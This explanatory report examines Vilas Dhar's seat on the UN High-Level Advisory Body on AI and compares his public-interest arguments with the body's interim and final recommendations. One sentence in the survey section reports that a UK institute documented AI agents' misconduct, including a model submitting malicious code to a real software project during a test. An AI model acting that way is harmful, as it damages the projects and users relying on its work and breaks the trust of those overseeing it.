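# Vilas Dhar and the UN High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence

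## The Advisory Body, the foundation and Dhar's seat

Vilas Dhar is an American computer scientist and lawyer who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that funds artificial intelligence (AI) projects in fields such as public health, climate and journalism. In October 2023 he joined the UN Secretary-General's 39-member High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of experts that spent a year working out how countries might govern AI together. The Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report, with seven recommendations, in September 2024.

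Dhar's membership is of interest because he runs a foundation that funds AI work and takes positions on who should pay for AI and who should govern it. The Advisory Body advised governments on both questions, among others. Dhar and the foundation argue that governments, charities and communities should fund, build and steer AI for public needs, as well as regulate companies (the "public-interest framing"). Where the UN's advice resembles that argument, Dhar may have influenced it, or the idea may have come from any of the 38 other members, the staff who supported them, or the instructions they all started with.

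### How the UN chose the members

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020 in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a programme for UN work on digital technology. Recruitment began only in 2023. Under the public call, the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), anyone could nominate an expert until 31 August, and experts could nominate themselves. Governments could also nominate people. No published record shows how Dhar was nominated.

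UN sources give different figures for the number of nominations. The Digital Cooperation Fund, the donor pool that paid for the project, reports more than 1,800 from 128 countries in its annual report, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2025). The United Nations reports over 2,000 in *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The larger number may include names that governments sent in separately, but neither source explains the difference. On either count, roughly one nominee in fifty got a seat.

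The UN first planned for "up to 32 experts", according to the United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, an early page that also appealed for donors. Guterres announced 39 members on 26 October 2023, 20 women and 19 men from 33 countries. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) includes the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, a Franciscan friar who lectures on ethics in Rome, and one executive each from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. The three members listed under the United States are Dhar, the political-risk consultant Ian Bremmer and the scholar Alondra Nelson. Dhar seems to have been the only member who headed a grant-making foundation.

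The body's co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google-Alphabet. Bremmer and Marietje Schaake, of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, were co-rapporteurs, a title usually given to the people responsible for a group's written report. The body was also to have an Executive Committee with someone from each stakeholder group: government, business, civil society and academia.

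Members met online for the first time on 27 October 2023. According to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's slides, *Governing AI for Humanity*, they then met in person three times, for seven days in total: in New York on 7–8 December 2023, in Geneva on 11–13 March 2024 and in Singapore on 28–29 May 2024. The New York meeting came two weeks before the interim report. Members did much of the remaining work in smaller working groups, which held more than 40 meetings, and through more than 50 consultations with over 2,000 outside experts and other interested people.

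### Instructions, staff and money

The Advisory Body's terms of reference, which the UN printed in both reports, required two documents. The first, due by 31 December 2023, was to outline options for the international governance of AI. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could also give detailed advice on the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency. The members treated this advice as optional. The Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), discusses such an agency but does not recommend one for the time being. The members finished on 19 September 2024, nearly three weeks late but three days before member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, at the UN's Summit of the Future.

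Other clauses required the members to avoid duplicating forums that already dealt with AI, to work through existing platforms and UN bodies instead, and to respect the "prerogatives" of states, regions and industry. A member who wanted the UN to build its own AI systems would probably have had trouble fitting the proposal into those terms.

At the launch, Guterres warned that a handful of companies and countries held most of the expertise in AI and that this could deepen global inequality, as UN News reported in *New UN Advisory Body aims to harness AI for the common good*. The members' tasks included finding the "opportunities and enablers" that would let AI speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN member states adopted for 2030. Enablers are what a country needs to use AI, chiefly skilled people, computing power and data. Concern for countries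 that lack these things was in the brief from the first day, before Dhar or any other member had contributed, which matters for any claim about his influence.

A small secretariat in the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, supported the body. Gill was himself one of the 39 members. Voluntary donors funded the secretariat, which the UN's regular budget did not cover. The project document, the Digital Cooperation Fund's *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists a first budget of $357,581, of which about $255,000 was for travel. Up to $63,317 went to the Envoy's office for help drafting the interim report, including the hire of one or more consultants to do research and prepare text. The secretariat's tasks for the whole project covered research, report drafting, opinion articles and speeches. The Envoy's office had to clear all communications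 about the body's work unless the parties agreed otherwise in writing.

Some of the wording in the reports may therefore come from people who were not members. The project document also lists minutes among the secretariat's planned outputs. Minutes could show who argued for what, which the reports cannot. The Digital Cooperation Fund's annual report describes the meetings without attributing views to individual members. It states that members reached a consensus that the world has a "global governance deficit" in AI and that the UN has a crucial part in closing it.

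### Whose views the reports carry

Both reports of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI carry nearly the same disclaimer, the final report at the front and the interim report in an annex. Members took part in their "personal capacity" and did not speak for their employers. Dhar therefore held his seat as an expert, not as the foundation's delegate, and his support for a report did not commit the foundation to anything in it. The same held for Manyika and Google. The disclaimer does not address where members' ideas came from, and the UN had picked them for expertise that many had gained in their jobs.

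The disclaimer also describes each report as a "majority consensus". Members did not have to endorse every point, and they affirmed only "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (probably meaning "unanimous"). Dhar's name in the annex is therefore good evidence that he accepted the reports in general, but not that he proposed, drafted or even liked a particular sentence. Since the disclaimer names no dissenters, he may also have lost the argument on a point that the foundation cares about.

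Dhar was formally an ordinary member. The final report puts titles beside four names, those of the co-chairs and co-rapporteurs, but not beside his. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* also lists him as a member, below the two chairs. No published record shows that he sat on the Executive Committee, whose members the UN's lists do not identify. He could have filled a civil-society place there, but that is a guess.

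No published record shows that Dhar led any of the Advisory Body's five working groups, and the interim report doesn't name the groups' leaders or members. The groups were Opportunities and Enablers, Risks and Challenges, Interoperability, Alignment with Norms and Values, and International Institutions. Opportunities and Enablers was the closest to the foundation's work, since its job was to find ways to use data and AI to advance the SDGs.

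The seat has also lapsed. The UN convened the Advisory Body for twelve months. Guterres could extend that period, but the United Nations' *Global Cooperation on AI Governance* now lists the body under "Earlier work". Any profile from 2025 or later that presents Dhar as a current member is out of date. The foundation's own biography, *About President Vilas S. Dhar*, uses the correct tense, "has served".

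### The foundation and its dealings with the UN

Dhar came to the foundation from law and non-profit work. He has bachelor's degrees in biomedical engineering and computer science from the University of Illinois, a law degree from New York University and a master's in public administration from Harvard. In Boston, he founded a public-interest law firm with his brother and led the Next Mile Project, an incubator for new non-profits, before becoming the foundation's first president. The Advisory Body was one of several advisory roles he has held. The US government nominated him as an expert to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, and he has also advised the OECD, the World Economic Forum and Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, so he could also make his case and pick up ideas outside the Advisory Body.

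The foundation's money comes from the late Patrick J. McGovern, who founded the magazines *Computerworld*, *Macworld* and *PCWorld*. In January 2024, early in Dhar's term at the UN, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How A.I. Could Solve Humanity's Biggest Problems* (2024) put the endowment at $1.2 billion and the grants since 2017 at $411 million, including more than $66 million for AI in the previous year. In *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024), the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced $73.5 million for 144 organisations. Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) counted 149 grants in 2025, worth more than $75 million. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation (2025) put its grants over the past decade at $500 million. The undated biography of Dhar puts the endowment at $1.5 billion.

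Besides making grants, the foundation employs its own data scientists and engineers. Dhar described the arrangement to The Chronicle of Philanthropy as "kind of like a tech company wholly owned by a philanthropy". Their first product lets newsroom editors reuse old investigative reporting with generative AI, and a second was to help foundations check the finances of the charities they support. It gives the software away under open licences. The foundation was already building AI on a small scale when Dhar joined a UN discussion about who should build it.

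The foundation was also working with the UN on DISHA (Data Insights for Social and Humanitarian Action), a project that gives aid agencies data and AI models for use after disasters. UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's innovation lab, runs the project and lists four founders in *What is DISHA?*: the McGovern Foundation, Google's charitable arm Google.org, the consultancy McKinsey and the Jain Family Institute. The founders supply money, unpaid staff time, technology and strategic advice. In the January 2024 interview, Dhar gave the example of using telecom data to see how people move after a disaster, and so where aid should go. Another tool uses satellite images to find damaged buildings six times faster, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Data Insights for Social and Humanitarian Act* (2025). The foundation was therefore working with one part of Guterres's organisation while its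 president sat on an advisory body that Guterres had appointed. Nothing in the record suggests that the partnership won Dhar his seat, and Google, the company of co-chair Manyika, had the same link through Google.org.

Funding the secretariat itself would have been a closer tie, but the McGovern Foundation is not listed among the donors to this part of the Digital Cooperation Fund. Under the project document, those donors would join an advisory group that met every quarter, heard updates and offered "strategic and technical advice". The UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2025) lists twelve donors, who had paid in a total of $7.16 million by the end of 2024. They are nine governments, the Gates Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Global Impact. The office's report for the following year (2026) lists the same twelve donors and a total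 of $8.58 million.

These accounts cover a single fund, which also paid for projects unrelated to the Advisory Body. They would not show in-kind help or money that reached the secretariat another way, but they are the best public evidence on this question. They show a donor tie for some other members but not for Dhar. The United Arab Emirates gave the fund $500,000, Germany about $753,000 and Singapore $110,000, and an official from each government sat on the Advisory Body.

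The foundation did give money to other parts of the UN. Its 2024 grants included one to UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, for work on the ethical governance of AI (Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, *McGovern Foundation awards $73.5 million for human-centered AI*, 2024). In 2025, after the Advisory Body's mandate had ended, the foundation gave a grant to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which had replaced the Envoy's office that housed the secretariat. Devex reported that the grant was for blueprints for centres to help close the AI divide, the gap between countries and communities that have what AI requires and those that do not.

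## What the interim and final reports recommended

### The interim report's argument

The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), published on 21 December, described a "global governance deficit" in AI. A few companies in even fewer countries developed the technology and received most of the benefits, while the harms fell unevenly. There were already plenty of guidelines, and many used the same words, such as fairness and transparency. But countries had not agreed on how to put them into practice, and national rules usually applied only within a country's borders. In many places, AI companies were in effect regulating themselves.

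The members also worried about "missed uses", meaning benefits people lose by being too cautious about AI. For example, using AI in schools may threaten children's privacy, but hundreds of millions of students lack good teaching materials, so avoiding AI has a downside too.

The interim report sets out five guiding principles for any new institution:

1. All people and countries should be able to benefit from AI and take part in governing it.
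2. Governance must serve the public interest.
3. Rules for AI should develop in step with rules for data, and with "data commons", pools of data that many people can use.
4. Governance should be universal, work through a network of institutions, and involve companies, academics and civil society as well as governments.
5. Governance should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other international commitments such as the SDGs.

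The second principle comes closest to the public-interest framing. The members noted that technology companies control most AI development and that AI products, like social media, can spread quickly across borders. They wrote that "do no harm" was necessary but not sufficient, and that those who build, deploy, control or use AI should be accountable for it throughout its life cycle. Self-regulation alone could not ensure this, so states should consistently enforce binding norms that put public interests before private ones.

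The principle also lists goals for policymakers: diversity, equity, inclusion, sustainability, well-being, competitive markets and healthy innovation. They should consider the benefits lost when AI is not used, give more groups a voice and make clear which responsibilities are public and which are private. According to the principle, this kind of governance also requires spending on public technology and infrastructure and on officials' skills.

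Most of the principle is about holding AI's makers and users to account, and one sentence is about public investment. The UN's press release, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), omits that sentence and presents the principle only as a matter of accountability.

The members then named seven functions that international institutions should perform, from "soft" ones such as research to "hard" ones such as enforcement. They divided these into 15 narrower tasks and estimated how long each would take to set up.

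| Function | Examples of the work | Estimated time to set up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess where AI is heading | Regular expert reports on trends and risks | 6–12 months |
| 2. Make countries' rules compatible | A global framework with UN endorsement | 6–24 months |
| 3. Harmonise standards and risk management | Links between national AI safety institutes | 12–24 months |
| 4. Help countries develop and use AI | Standards for testing data, training for officials | 12–24 months |
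| 5. Share talent, computing power and data | Common data sets, access to computers for researchers | 12–24 months |
| 6. Monitor risks and respond to emergencies | Incident reports, an emergency response capacity | 36 months |
| 7. Ensure compliance and accountability | Binding norms where necessary, reporting by states | 24–36 months |

The interim report left the choice of which institutions should do this work to the next phase, an approach it called "form follows function."

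Early reviewers found the interim report promising but vague. The law professor David Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, praised its attention to present harms and to countries outside the centres of AI development, but thought its principles too abstract to govern with. The third, for instance, calls for both privacy and wider use of data but gives no rule for when they conflict. Kaye was puzzled that a report so concerned with concentrated power did not mention antitrust law. He also asked why countries' rules should be "interoperable", or able to work together, if the main gain was predictability for multinational companies. Although the fifth principle relies on human rights law, the report never mentions the UN's own human rights office.

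In *PAI's Response to the UN's Governing AI for Humanity Interim Report* (2024), the non-profit Partnership on AI welcomed the report but saw an "urgent need" to turn its principles into practical guidance. Partnership on AI recommended using its own guidance to do this.

The final report addressed some of this. It stated that human rights must be at the centre of AI governance and apply to every recommendation, and it gave the UN human rights office a part in several of them. On interoperability, it reported that businesses, including small ones in developing countries, had complained that inconsistent standards raise their costs. It left antitrust to national and regional authorities but suggested it as a topic for UN workshops.

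### The evidence in the final report

The final report keeps the five principles and adds figures on who takes part in international decisions about AI. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles
- the G20's AI principles
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI
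- a statement by G7 ministers
- the declaration from the AI summit at Bletchley
- the ministerial statement from the AI summit in Seoul

Seven countries were party to all seven initiatives, and 118 were party to none. These included 48 of the 54 African countries and 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, but none of the 29 in the UN's group of Western states. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), the press release for the final report, cites both totals as evidence that most people have no say in decisions about AI.

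The first total partly reflects the choice of initiatives. The seven countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which make up the G7. Because the sample included a statement by G7 ministers, any other country was unlikely to be counted in all seven initiatives. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it is also limited because the members excluded the UN's own agreements on AI and did not count a country as a participant merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. It counts the countries missing from groups outside the UN, which is the gap the members wanted the UN to fill.

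Computing power was also scarce outside rich countries. According to the final report, none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. This is an indirect measure based on a general ranking of supercomputers, and the report notes that most of these machines lack graphics processing units, the chips that advanced AI needs.

Charitable money followed a similar pattern. The members cited a McKinsey analysis of grants from a database made up mostly of US foundations. It found that only 10% of the grants for AI projects related to the SDGs between 2018 and 2023 went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries.

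The members commissioned a survey on AI risk from the Envoy's office, which polled experts between 13 and 25 May 2024 and received 348 responses from 68 countries. The office invited people from its own and the members' networks, including participants in the body's consultations, then added others by referral, especially from regions with less of a voice in AI debates. Half the respondents were nationals of countries in the Western group, and about a fifth were American. The results reflect the views of an international, well-connected group and may not hold for AI experts in general.

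Overall, 71% of respondents were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Of the 14 kinds of harm the office asked about, damage to the integrity of information, for example through disinformation, ranked first at 78%, followed by military use by states at 75% and inequality from unequal control and ownership of AI at 74%. Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems ranked second from last at 42%, though respondents outside the Western group worried more about them than those inside it. These answers date from May 2024. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute documented misconduct by AI agents, including a model that submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test.

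### Science, rules and a UN office

Three of the seven recommendations concern shared knowledge and rules. The first is an international scientific panel on AI, with 30 to 50 unpaid experts serving in a personal capacity, as the Advisory Body's own members did. It would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on how AI could help with the Sustainable Development Goals, and extra reports when new risks emerged. It would mostly collect and explain existing research, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

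The second recommendation is a policy dialogue, open to governments and other interested groups, that would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. Countries would compare their approaches to governing AI, discuss the panel's findings and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The members stressed that they did not want global governance of every aspect of AI, which they thought impossible and undesirable.

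The third recommendation is a standards exchange. By the members' count, the main international standards bodies had adopted 117 AI standards by June 2024, up from 3 in 2018, yet common terms such as "fairness" and "safety" still had no agreed definitions. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify gaps, but the UN would not add standards of its own.

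The seventh recommendation was for a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support these bodies and the three described below. It would report to the Secretary-General, coordinate the UN's work on AI and borrow staff from UN agencies where possible.

Global Partners Digital, a digital policy organisation that had supported the members' work throughout the year, objected to this plan. In *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), it argued that the members had dropped the principle of "form follows function" and were now filling gaps in a patchwork. It wanted more emphasis on common norms based on human rights, and thought the UN should set up ways to monitor risks and harmonise standards before helping countries gain access to AI.

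Comparing the functions with the recommendations partly supports this. The softer functions all have some counterpart among the proposed bodies, but most of the harder ones do not. Voluntary sharing of incidents falls well short of the emergency response in function 6, and none of the seven bodies would enforce rules. The human rights complaint is more difficult to judge. The final report covers human rights more than the interim one does, but Global Partners Digital was asking specifically for a bigger role for the UN's human rights bodies and standards in aligning countries' rules.

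The organisation also objected that one office, probably in New York, would house most of the new bodies and processes. It feared that civil society groups would lose influence, because they can now take part in many separate UN agencies and forums. The members had described the office as "light" and as a partner to other institutions. They suggested that existing standards organisations lead the first standards summit and that a UN trade law body start the data framework. But the office would also design the global fund and publish a yearly list of investment priorities, so it could have considerable influence over funding even without running everything itself.

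### The network, the fund and the data framework

The remaining recommendations aim to give more countries what they need to build and use AI. In August 2024 the Envoy's office surveyed just over 120 experts on AI's benefits. Of those who answered on the SDGs, 46% thought AI was likely to have a major positive impact on progress in richer countries within three years, compared with 21% for poorer countries. The experts rated poor infrastructure and lack of computing power as the biggest obstacles in poorer countries.

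The fourth recommendation is a capacity development network of training and research centres with ties to the UN. The members wanted at least one or two centres in each region. The centres would train public officials to govern AI and give researchers and social entrepreneurs the means to build AI for local needs. For example, a team without powerful computers could get time on another centre's machines to adapt a model to local conditions. The centres would also offer online courses, fellowships and "sandboxes", controlled settings where developers can test a system before release.

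The plan relies partly on existing computers. The members noted that computing capacity often sits idle and that centres could share it, although differences in hardware and competing demands for urgent work would make this difficult. They compared the idea to a "distributed" CERN, the European physics laboratory where countries pool money, equipment and researchers. The new AI office would help arrange access. The network was meant to strengthen national centres, not to gather equipment and talent in one place.

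The global fund for AI, the fifth recommendation, would pay for part of this. Public and private donors would contribute money or in-kind support, with no required amount. Companies could offer staff time, training, computing power, models or data at below-market cost. The board would include governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies, so a foundation such as McGovern could in principle both contribute and help decide how to spend the money.

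The members put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including help in kind. They called the estimate indicative and noted that it was less than 1% of estimated private investment in AI in 2023. The fund would buy four main things:

- shared computers for training small and medium-sized models, such as one that teaches farmers in their own language
- test environments where developers could adapt open-source models using local data
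- high-quality data sets for SDG needs that offer companies no commercial reward
- research, for example on ways to link computers and models in different places

Users would pay reasonable fees towards running costs.

The members declined to promise access to the most advanced computing power. They wrote that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to get it, and that computers are useless without skilled people and data. They cited a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run for a large language model, which is a fifth of the lower estimate for the fund's annual budget. Their aim was to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country had a basic capacity to understand AI and adapt it to its own needs.

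In *What the AI report gets right—and what should alarm you*, Bilal Mateen (2024) questioned whether a separate fund was the right way to finance AI. Mateen, the chief AI officer of the global health organisation PATH, had contributed to the report and agreed that AI needed dedicated investment. But existing health funds were already struggling to raise money, and he doubted that the people running a general AI fund would understand the needs of each field. He suggested that the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, for instance, could manage more AI investments itself. He thought a new mechanism might still make sense for computing power, which different fields can share.

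The members argued that a new fund was needed because no existing one had both the scale and the mandate. The digital stream of the UN's Joint SDG Fund, for example, had financed only one project, worth $250,000. That shows how little money was available, but it doesn't rule out Mateen's alternative of giving existing funds a larger role.

The sixth recommendation is a global framework for the data used to train AI. It responds partly to gaps where nobody has collected data, often about poor regions or needs with no commercial value. In health care, around half of the leading data sets come from about a dozen organisations, all but two of them in North America. People whose births or finances are unrecorded may also be unable to get credit or government benefits.

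The UN Commission on International Trade Law, or a similar agency, would start the process. Countries would agree on definitions, principles and common standards for recording where training data comes from. They would then add practical tools one at a time, such as model contracts for sharing data across borders, marketplaces for anonymised data, and data trusts. In a data trust, people or organisations pool access to their data and set the terms of its use. Trustees control access under those terms, while the owners keep their legal rights. For example, a group of clinics could let researchers use patient records to train a model for one purpose only.

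None of this needs to be binding law. The framework would not create new data rights or prescribe how existing ones apply internationally. Kaye's question about what should happen when privacy and access conflict would therefore remain a matter for national and regional law. Data trusts would help only where the people concerned agree to share their data.

### Why the members did not propose an agency

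Some people consulted by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted a new organisation with "muscle and teeth", but the advisory body concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Such powers would first require treaty obligations, and member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. The members also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

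They examined the obvious model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, and found it fits AI poorly. That agency helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully in return for guarantees not to build weapons. This bargain is easier to police than a similar one for AI would be, because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and states control much of the material. AI has far more uses, companies hold much of the capability, and AI weapons may be neither expensive nor hard to hide.

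The final report names three developments that could justify a move towards an agency:

- the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members said was not present in the systems of 2024

An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, check that states were meeting their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. The members gave no test for when any of the three conditions had been met, and they acknowledged that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear. In the meantime, they proposed that the scientific panel commission research on the question and that the policy dialogue share incident reports. Member states would decide whether to begin negotiations.

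## Dhar's own statements set against the reports

### The public-interest framing

Dhar had worked out much of his position before he joined the Advisory Body. In *Vilas Dhar on Transforming Power Through AI*, an essay apparently from August 2023, he argued that people everywhere should own AI as well as use it. By ownership he meant that people in his grandfather's village in India, or in the Illinois town where he grew up, could develop AI tools and influence the rules for them. He feared that those who already had power over AI would otherwise monopolise it. He also wanted investment in technology for public needs, but did not say who should pay.

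Dhar was more explicit about money in the interview that The Chronicle of Philanthropy published on 19 January 2024. He complained of a "missing middle" in the public debate about AI. Some people warned that AI would be unfair or opaque in the short term, a worry he thought important, and a much smaller group warned of long-term threats to human existence. He thought hardly anyone was proposing to use "public trust and public funds" to build AI products that would improve people's lives. He thought philanthropy should provide the capital and expertise, though he admitted that foundations were not ready.

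By September 2024, Dhar wanted governments to keep regulating technology companies but also to become "the primary decision makers about our technological future". He said this in a Politico interview in the week of the final report (Robertson, 2024, *5 questions for Vilas Dhar*). He also wanted them to pay for education, public data sets and public computing power. His model was the American space programme, in which the government had given the country a vision of what the technology was for.

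He has held this position since. In January 2025 he told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2025) that AI for public purpose would require governments to "deeply invest". In a later, undated interview with Imminent, he compared AI to water systems, electricity and roads, which people expect to be safe and publicly accountable. He conceded that this would be uncomfortable for companies, which would have to meet standards like those in zoning or environmental law. In *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* (2026), he asked whether AI would become shared infrastructure or "rented capacity" that a few companies sell back to the public. In November 2026 he was still discussing how to fund "AI for all" on the Brookings podcast *Who decides the future of AI?* (2026).

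Of these statements, only the August 2023 essay predates his term. Where the later ones resemble the reports, Dhar may have shaped the reports, learned from them, or been promoting a document he had helped produce. Promotion is most likely in the September 2024 statements, which he made to the press and the public as part of the launch.

### Public money, independent science and a say for communities

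Dhar argues for public funding of useful products that companies have no reason to build. In a 2025 WNYC radio interview, *The U.N. Talks Artificial Intelligence*, he gave the example of a coastal community facing rising seas. It needs a model to help it decide where to protect mangrove forests and where to build new dock walls, but no technology company sells one. He said philanthropy was paying for such work and he hoped governments would do so at scale.

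The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reasoned similarly in its interim report. The members wrote that AI for the SDGs could not depend on current market practices or on the "benevolence of a handful of technology companies". They called for countries to invest in talent, data and computing power, with international help as a supplement. Dhar himself made the connection to the final report when he cited its global fund in the Politico interview.

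Dhar set out his view of science at a panel that the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, held with the UN University on 19 September 2024, the day the final report came out. He argued that a few loud voices supplied most of the public's information about AI, and that their motives were commercial as well as scientific. He said good policy needed science "apart from the puffery of commercial needs" and scientists from outside the famous technology hubs. Dhar, a computer scientist, said he knew of no single institution where an ordinary citizen could easily find a comprehensive scientific view.

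The members had identified nearly the same problem nine months earlier, when they noted that no authoritative body independently assessed where AI was heading. Their solution also relied on companies, because AI laboratories hold much of the relevant information, and the interim report proposed arrangements for giving researchers access to it. This point does little to distinguish Dhar, though, because three other speakers at the Carnegie Council, the ambassadors of Zambia and Sweden and the head of the UN's telecommunications agency, also wanted the scientific panel to be independent, impartial or "truly scientific".

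Dhar also wants the people AI affects to help shape it. The interim report expresses this idea most clearly in a text box on climate change. According to the box, AI tools struggle to catch on when they do not reflect local people's experience, even if the developers have enough computing power, data and talent. People without technical training should therefore contribute from the first idea to the finished project. In the final report, the members wanted their capacity network to support open, "bottom-up" AI development.

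Most of what the members wrote about inclusion, however, concerns countries and organised groups that lack a voice in international decisions. Dhar's more recent proposals are closer to daily life. In the 2026 essay, he called for a public hearing before a school district buys a grading algorithm, and for people to have a right to know when a model has been used to judge them and to appeal. None of the seven recommendations would create such a right.

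### Minerals, safe water and missing data

Dhar's words match the reports most closely on data that markets do not collect. At the Carnegie Council, an online audience member asked how mature the world's rules for data were. Dhar answered that people should also consider what the data is about. He said that anyone who searched public data sets for deposits of rare earth minerals in "frontline environments" would find detailed maps, but would find very little on sources of safe drinking water at the surface in the same areas.

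He blamed the difference on commercial value. A mining company will pay to know where minerals are, but nobody makes comparable profits from mapping a village's water. Dhar concluded that governments, charities and companies had a responsibility to invest in data about people's vulnerability. He named no data sets and gave no figures to support the contrast.

The interim report contains a similar argument, again in the climate box. One of its remedies is to train models on data that represents everyone, which would combine commercially viable data from companies with data that "fills in the gaps", paid for by non-profits, philanthropies and governments. Dhar's answer also distinguishes data that has a market from data that does not, but he adds companies to the groups that would pay for the second kind.

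Other parts of the box also sound like the work of a foundation president. It includes a complaint about organisations that build separate, proprietary tools as they compete for private or philanthropic money, and a wish for cheaper computing so that non-profits can build free and open AI products. Dhar's foundation was giving away open-source software at the time. But the box has no named author, and consultants or other members with experience of the charity world could have written it.

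The final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI calls the problem "missing data", and distinguishes it from the misuse of data, such as breaches of privacy, and from missed uses, where nobody exploits data that exists. It applies the term to large parts of the world that are "data poor", and links it to AI systems that ignore some languages and cultures. Dhar's example is slightly different. The frontline areas he describes have plenty of data about minerals but little about water, so the gap is in what people have chosen to measure as well as where.

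The climate box appeared in December 2023 and Dhar told the water story in September 2024, so he could have taken the idea from the box. His August 2023 essay does not mention missing data. A draft of the box with his name on it, or a version of the water story from before October 2023, would be much better evidence that the idea came from him. The resemblance is still suggestive, and it is reasonable to think that Dhar at least agreed with the passage.

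### Other possible sources of the same ideas

People were publicly discussing gaps in climate data before the members first met. In August 2023 a study in the journal *npj Climate Action* warned that biased data made AI less useful for climate work in developing countries. Ramit Debnath, one of the researchers, told the news site SciDev.Net in *Data bias fuelling flawed AI climate predictions* that anyone building AI for climate action must know about the gaps and what it would take to reduce them. The title of a Gates Cambridge article on the same research, *Is filling data holes the key to climate justice?*, is close to the phrase in the climate box.

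The box's point about local experience was not new either. A July 2023 essay on the anthropology blog CASTAC argued that adaptation to climate change differs from place to place, so tools made with rich countries' data and money may not suit poorer ones. *Does Artificial Intelligence have a role in helping fight human-caused climate change?*, an undated article from another foundation, the Rockefeller Foundation, similarly recommends that governments, companies, scientists and civil society work together to find the gaps in climate data and pool what they have.

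Guterres's plans also contained parts of the public-interest framing. His 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation promoted "digital public goods", including open data and open AI models, as a way to reach the SDGs. His 2023 policy brief on the planned Global Digital Compact proposed that countries pool data, AI expertise and infrastructure for the same purpose. Any member or anyone in the secretariat could have drawn on these documents.

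Some of Dhar's colleagues shared his wish to do more than regulate. GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI* describes a panel at the Summit of the Future where Dhar, Bremmer, Artigas, Nelson, Manyika and others agreed that governance should help society use AI as well as restrain it. That view suits both Google, which sells AI, and a charity that wants public alternatives, so it is weak evidence of Dhar's influence. Support for public ownership of computing power would be better evidence, because companies that rent out computing power have less reason to want it.

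The members wrote that the final report "has many authors". They received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. Mateen belonged to a wider group of about 100 experts who contributed to the text.

Others outside the UN also frame AI this way. Jeelani, in *Future of AI is a governance question, not a technology race*, counts Dhar among the earliest people to argue for governing AI as long-term civic infrastructure. But Palfrey (2025), who heads the MacArthur Foundation, makes a related case in *Future Problem-Solving*. He argues that new digital technologies have mostly served private ends, and that AI, open data and fairer philanthropy could help solve public problems. His essay came out after both UN reports, so it could not have influenced them, but it shows that a foundation president could hold such views without getting them from Dhar.

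### Where Dhar and the reports part

Dhar wants governments to lead. The members' main financial proposal, the global fund, would rely on voluntary contributions and aim to give countries a basic level of access. This is far less ambitious than a space programme, partly because the members were advising on international governance and could not set national budgets. They did call for national investment in their interim report, but they did not ask governments in either report to take the lead in deciding what AI should become.

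Dhar and the reports also differ on who should own data and computing capacity. On WNYC, Dhar called for both to be "actually owned by governments rather than owned by technology companies". He said he hoped Current AI, a separate initiative, would raise about $2.5 billion for public AI. The advisory body was less particular about ownership, and its proposed fund would accept in-kind contributions from companies. These would help poorer countries sooner but could leave them dependent on the donors.

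Dhar's view of how much computing power is needed is closer to the members' view than his talk of space programmes suggests. He told The Innovator that the aim was often "just enough computing to meet local needs", and he favoured smaller, more efficient models. The members likewise wrote that more computing power might not always be the answer.

A smaller difference concerns disinformation, which experts in the members' 2024 survey ranked among their most worrying harms. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy interview, Dhar doubted that disinformation was the real threat. He was more afraid that AI would learn how a person makes decisions and then manipulate that person with entirely true messages. Rules against false content would not cover such messages. The interim report also lists manipulation and "nudging" as risks to individuals.

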